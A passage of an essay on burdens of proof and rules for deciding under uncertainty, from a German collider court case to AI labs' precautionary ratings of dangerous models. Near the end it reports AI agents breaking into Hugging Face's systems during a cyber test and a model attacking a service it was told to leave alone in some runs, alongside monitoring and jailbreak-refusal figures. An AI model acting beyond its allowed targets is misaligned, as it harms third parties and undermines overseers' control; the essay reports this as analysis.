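In the collider case, the Bundesverfassungsgericht said that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. The current state of science must, for practical purposes, rule out a disaster on an apocalyptic scale. If scientists can't fully exclude such a disaster and someone can explain coherently how it would happen, the state must take precautions or stay out of the experiment. But the person who complains has to give that explanation first. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, officials couldn't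 tell a relevant warning from a mere prophecy. By their account, even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. AFP's *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as saying that the woman who brought the complaint could not "give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

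This is a better rule than either presumption alone. A critic only has to show how the disaster could happen, not prove that it will, and then the people who want to run the experiment have to do the harder work of ruling it out. The rule would be unfair, though, if critics couldn't get the expertise needed to give a coherent account.

Johnson thinks this is a real problem. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there to do research, and the other half tend to know them. All five members of the group that reviewed the LHC's safety worked in CERN's theory division. He also shows how the claims of safety became stronger as people repeated them. Giddings and Mangano's paper on black holes had allowed for an insignificant risk. The review group, which relied on their work, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the group's report as "proof". CERN's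 chief scientific officer told a journalist that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero rather than very small.

Johnson suggests that judges who can't assess the physics should look at the people behind it. Judges could ask whether the experts' careers depend on the answer, how many judgement calls the safety argument requires, and whether the same experts are as trusting of experts in other fields. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, was confident that the LHC was safe, but warned that financial experts had overlooked unlikely events and had conflicts of interest. Such concerns are a good reason to ask for an outside review but a poor reason to stop an experiment, because a close-knit group of physicists can still be right about black holes.

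### Do defaults explain the disagreement?

A default can also take the form of a starting probability. Evidence strong enough to raise an estimate of 1 per cent to 9 per cent would raise an estimate of 50 per cent to 91 per cent. Two people who started with those estimates would still disagree after seeing the evidence, even if both had weighed it correctly, and each might think the other was ignoring it.

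People who worry about AI sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. They are assuming a high starting probability, because they treat extinction as the default and ask for evidence against it. Sceptics who ask what evidence there is that AI will kill anyone are assuming a low starting probability.

Your starting estimate matters most when a danger is hard to study, because there is little evidence to correct it. Suppose you put a danger at 10 per cent and think a proper study would have a 90 per cent chance of lowering your estimate to 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of raising it to 91 per cent. The study would probably reassure you, but until someone does it, your estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Dangers that nobody can study may therefore stay on people's lists after better-understood ones have dropped off, whether or not they are greater.

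The best evidence that starting points drive the disagreement is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of AI, in which worried participants and sceptics began from different assumptions about how the world usually changes. But the study had only 22 participants, and it can't show whether their assumptions came before their views on AI. Someone who already thinks AI is safe may choose a starting point that fits that view.

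Nielsen's evidence is anecdotal, drawn from the people he has met and what he has read. In 2023 he hadn't yet read a good argument for very low existential risk from superintelligence by anyone who believed the risk was that low. The best counterarguments he knew came from Katja Grace and David Krueger, two researchers who were very concerned about the risk. He suspected that most sceptics had never seriously considered the danger, but he also thought that many worried people poorly understood the arguments against their view. Narayanan and Kapoor have since published a long sceptical argument, so his remark about what he had read is out of date. His suspicion may still be true of sceptics who haven't written anything.

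There is much better evidence that defaults affect what people do. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, though they could still opt out. Participation rose from about half to 86 per cent. But people may accept a default like this without changing their beliefs. A more relevant experiment would give two groups the same evidence about a technology, ask one whether the case for danger is good enough and the other whether the case for safety is, and then ask both for the probability of catastrophe. If their probabilities differed much, the burden of proof would be affecting beliefs as well as decisions.

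### Questions that expose a hidden default

People seldom announce their default, but a few questions usually reveal it:

- If nobody produces any more evidence, what will people do? Whatever they would do is the default, even if they say they have no opinion.
- Who has looked for the missing evidence, and would they probably have found it?
- What would be enough to change the answer, and can anyone get that evidence without first doing the dangerous thing?
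- Is the conclusion that something is true, or only that people should act as if it were?
- When someone says "by default", what are they assuming that governments, companies and engineers will do?
- Would the person who sets the standard of proof accept it if it favoured the other side?

The question about getting the evidence is the hardest for anyone who wants to ban a technology until someone proves it safe. Supporters of the proposed ban on mirror bacteria can answer it fairly well, because scientists can test mirror proteins without building a whole organism.

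## Acting while the question is open

A question about a dangerous technology may stay open for decades, but somebody has to decide this year whether to fund the laboratory, switch on the machine or release the software. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, because people run the risk if the work continues in the meantime and lose the benefits if it stops. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for deciding without knowing the answer.

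### Big bang, low bar

The title of the philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) is a slogan for an old safety principle: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack is a much worse mistake. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because they think convicting the innocent is worse.

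So dismissing a possible catastrophe takes stronger evidence than asking people to look into it. Price mainly criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that leading AI researchers took the danger seriously, and that the editors can't have had the expertise to be as certain as a dismissal requires. He doesn't claim that the danger is real.

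He cites the space shuttle Challenger as a warning. In January 1986 engineers argued for hours against launching it after a freezing night, because the cold might make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a rate of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

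Price suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, roughly one in ten million, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. By his own principle, this limit is far too high. If every accident killed 200 people, each flight would cause 0.00002 expected deaths. A risk to eight billion people would have to be about one in 400 trillion to match that, and no safety argument is reliable enough to show that a risk is so small. The acceptable risk depends on what people give up by avoiding the harm as well as on the size of the harm.

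### Expected value

People who decide by expected value multiply the harm by its probability and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. Suppose a technology might kill a billion people, and a precaution would certainly prevent this, but the money it costs could save 10,000 lives if spent on hospitals. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above one in 100,000, because the expected number of deaths is then above 10,000. If the precaution had only a 50 per cent chance of working, the threshold would be one in 50,000.

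The threshold probability for taking a precaution is the loss it would cause divided by the harm it would prevent, so it falls as the harm grows, as Price says, and also as the loss shrinks. A precaution that would cause ten deaths but prevent a billion would be worth taking if the probability of catastrophe were above one in 100 million. A danger may therefore be likely enough to justify safeguards but not a ban.

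### Precaution with four conditions

Expected value is hard to use when nobody can defend a single probability. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many versions, which share the idea that people should sometimes act against a serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen.

One way to make this exact is the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. By itself the rule is much too cautious. If a safe option pays 7 or 6 and a risky one pays 15 or 5, people who follow maximin refuse the risky one even when it has a 99 per cent chance of paying 15. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

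- nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are credible.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. His version is much more plausible than plain maximin, but most disputes about technology are about whether his conditions hold. One condition is that people care little about the gains, which isn't true of someone who hopes that AI will cure most cancers. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim to have found a core principle, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

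Maximin also leads to strange choices about precautions that might fail. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding an iron compound might save the lake, be unnecessary or fail to help, but it would harm animals that drink the water. The worst outcome is to add the compound and lose the lake anyway, so maximin rules out adding it.

Minimax regret is a rival rule, under which people compare each outcome with the best they could have achieved in the same circumstances. Hansson scored the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm from the iron as a loss of 5. Failing to treat a lake that iron would have saved means a regret of 7, while adding iron to no purpose means a regret of 5, so people who follow this rule add the iron. Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the truly cautious choice, but by that reasoning nobody should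 pay for a vaccine against a deadly pandemic if it might not work.

### The risk of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a stricter rule for a narrower set of dangers. They compare these dangers to the ruin of a gambler, who has lost everything and so can't win anything back. If an action might cause harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction, they would forbid it until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, whatever its benefits.

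One of their arguments is about repetition. A one in 10,000 risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of ruin, and after 50,000 times the chance is over 99 per cent. This is a good reason to judge a policy by all the times people will follow it. However, ruin becomes nearly certain only if the risk stays about the same. If people learnt enough each time to halve it, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000.

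Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite and no benefit can outweigh it. But if any chance of ruin has infinite expected harm, a one in a trillion chance is as bad as an even chance, and people can't choose between two policies that both carry some risk of ruin. They avoid part of this problem by treating some dangers as practically impossible, because nature has survived trillions of similar variations.

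The rule depends heavily on which dangers count. Taleb and colleagues would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary costs and benefits, because an accident does local harm. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants. But a gene can spread widely without doing much harm. The harms they discuss, such as untested proteins in food and uniform crops that fail together, would not obviously end civilisation. People would have to ask biologists whether they could, but Taleb and colleagues play down biologists' expertise, and compare consulting them to asking a carpenter about the odds at roulette.

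### Precautions have risks too

Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strongest versions of the principle forbid every course of action, because they rule out every risk. He prefers to balance costs against benefits, but he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that hardly anyone proposes a rule against every risk. They say their versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Taleb and colleagues add that everyday risks such as crossing the road are different, because one person's mistake doesn't kill everyone else.

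These replies answer the charge of paralysis, but a precaution may still create a danger as large as the one it prevents. Suppose the precaution that causes 10,000 deaths is a worldwide surveillance system, and that it also has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a tyranny that kills a billion people. This adds 10,000 expected deaths, so by expected value the system is worth having only if the chance of the original catastrophe is above one in 50,000. Under plain maximin, people would have to reject the system however likely the original catastrophe was, because the worst outcome is a billion deaths without the system and a billion plus 10,000 with it.

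Taleb and colleagues partly share Sunstein's concern. They would rather remove the source of a danger than add a new intervention, which may have unforeseen effects.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough harm can make up for a tiny probability, people can win any argument by describing a larger harm. In a story Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward in return. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the mugger raises the reward until the calculation favours handing over the wallet. The same reasoning could stop nearly all research, just as Ord and colleagues' formula seemed to forbid dropping a pencil.

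Price calls the objection reasonable and says any practical answer will have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The results of the forecasting tournament support him. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI is hundreds of times the threshold of one in 100,000. His reply is less helpful for a danger whose probability does seem to be one in a billion.

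Another answer is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, but people can divide a large risk into small ones. If the cut-off is one in a million, 1,000 laboratories could each run a one-in-two-million risk of causing the disaster without anyone objecting, and the chance that at least one of them caused it would be about one in 2,000.

A better answer is that describing a larger harm isn't evidence for it. If the mugger promises a thousand times as much, and Pascal thinks the new promise is more than a thousand times less likely to be kept, the offer is worse. It also helps to check whether any evidence could show that a probability is above or below the threshold. Experiments and accident records can sometimes show this when the threshold is one in 100,000. If the harm were the loss of 10^30 future lives, a precaution that led to 10,000 deaths would be worth taking at any probability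 above one in 10^26, and no evidence could show whether a probability was above or below that.

### One decision under each rule

Suppose the evidence about the technology that might kill a billion people supports only an imprecise probability, between one in ten million and one in a hundred. The expected number of deaths is then between 100 and ten million. The precaution is still certain to work and still causes 10,000 deaths.

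| Rule | Buy the precaution? |
|---|---|
| Price's principle | Take the danger seriously, because the top of the range is 1,000 times the threshold |
| Expected value, bottom of the range | No, 100 expected deaths are fewer than 10,000 |
| Expected value, top of the range | Yes, ten million expected deaths are more than 10,000 |
| Expected value, every tenfold step equally likely | Yes, the average is about 870,000 expected deaths |
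| Gardiner's principle | Yes, if all four conditions hold |
| Minimax regret | Yes, wasting 10,000 lives is better than losing a billion |
| The ruin rule | No answer, unless the deaths would lead to irreversible collapse |

Most of the rules favour the precaution, but for different reasons. Gardiner's rule supports it less securely than it seems to, because it is hard to claim that people care little about 10,000 lives. The ruin rule may not apply, because about seven billion people would survive. If it did apply, buying a safeguard would be enough only if scientists were nearly certain that it would work. Otherwise, people would have to stop using the technology.

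Expected value gives no single answer across the range of probabilities, so people have to decide how much weight each part of the range deserves. Whether to buy the precaution isn't very sensitive to this choice. Someone who puts nearly all the weight on a probability of one in ten million should still buy it if they give one in a hundred a weight of more than about 0.1 per cent. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) discusses rules that give extra weight to the worst cases without ignoring the others, and these rules would strengthen the case for the precaution.

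Research that narrows the range is useful only if it might change the decision. Suppose each tenfold step in the range is equally likely to contain the correct figure, and a perfect study could reveal that figure. There is a 40 per cent chance that it would be below one in 100,000. People could then skip the precaution, which would save 10,000 lives and cause about 2,150 expected deaths, a net saving of about 7,850 lives. The study is therefore worth 40 per cent of that, or about 3,100 lives. A study that could only raise the bottom of the range to one in a million would be worth nothing for this decision, because people would buy the precaution anyway.

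The same perfect study would be worth about 860,000 lives to a government that would otherwise do nothing, because it would probably show that the precaution was needed. But the government could get nearly all of that benefit by buying the precaution without the study.

Research also takes time. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, a year of study without the precaution would result in about 87,000 expected deaths, far more than the 3,100 lives a perfect study could save. It would be better to start the precaution at once, do the research, and drop the precaution if the danger turns out to be small. This works only if people can reverse the precaution and recover most of its cost.

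### When AI companies "cannot rule out" a danger

AI developers make decisions like this when they can't tell whether a new model has a dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which its policy required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out as it had for earlier models. In one test, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet. Anthropic added filters to block a narrow range of dangerous answers and made the model harder to steal. The company made the judgement itself and called the measures precautionary and provisional.

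Two months later OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, a "High" rating in biology. The test for that rating was whether the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could. OpenAI made the system refuse more requests, monitored its use more closely and acted against the accounts of people who tried to misuse it. Both companies still released their products. The safeguards were much less burdensome than withholding a product would have been, so even a low probability of harm could justify them.

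The next case led to more disruption. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it could act by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at this level during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

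OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. The delays were also a response to a July cyber test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

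OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to "yes" on the cyber question. The biological question has been much harder to settle, and Hong and colleagues' trial with novices was inconclusive. Testers can let a model attack a computer and see whether it succeeds, but testing whether it helps with biological work takes many people and weeks in a laboratory. But cyber tests can be dangerous, as Hugging Face found.

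On 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The company had decided that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

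The company's judgement that Astra had reached the Critical level is fairly credible, because the rating led to delays and restrictions. More outside checking is needed of its judgement that the safeguards were good enough, because that judgement allowed the release. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber requests from people trying to get round its rules. It did not refuse about one in 12, though other safeguards might have stopped those.

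The UK's AI Security Institute has since provided outside evidence about the ability. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 11 runs that finished, and a newer version did so in all 12. An older model never succeeded. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended, and no security team was trying to stop them.

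In early November 2026, OpenAI gave selected customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws. It rated this model Critical too, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The model attacked a service it had been told to leave alone in 0.07 per cent of test runs without extra safety instructions, and in none with them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification of the company's results is limited.

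Withholding the model would also have had risks, as Sunstein would expect. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla has since fixed many of them. Attackers might otherwise have found them first. The framework covers harms as small as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, so a Critical rating doesn't mean that a model could kill hundreds of millions of people. But OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't include an estimate of the probability of the harms the framework covers, or a probability above which the company would refuse to release a model, so outsiders can't check whether the benefits justify the risk.
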